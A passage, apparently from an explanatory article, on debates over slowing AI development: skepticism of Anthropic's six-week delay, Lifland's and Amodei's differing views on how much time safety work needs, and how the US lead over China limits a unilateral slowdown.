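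Others doubted that Anthropic meant it. When the company earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". A six-week delay is some evidence against that, since it came shortly after Anthropic began selling shares to the public, but the evidence is weak if the delay sets the company back only a few days.

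Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks stopping is neither possible nor desirable, and that a slowdown among democracies, backed by export controls, could provide much of the time needed. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as America could without losing.

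Even by Amodei's figures, the United States can't gain enough time for safety work by itself. He wants an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using the whole lead for safety would provide a year at best, and China would have caught up by the end of it. To get a second year, the United States would have to slow China down with chip controls, persuade it to slow down too, or accept second place for a while.
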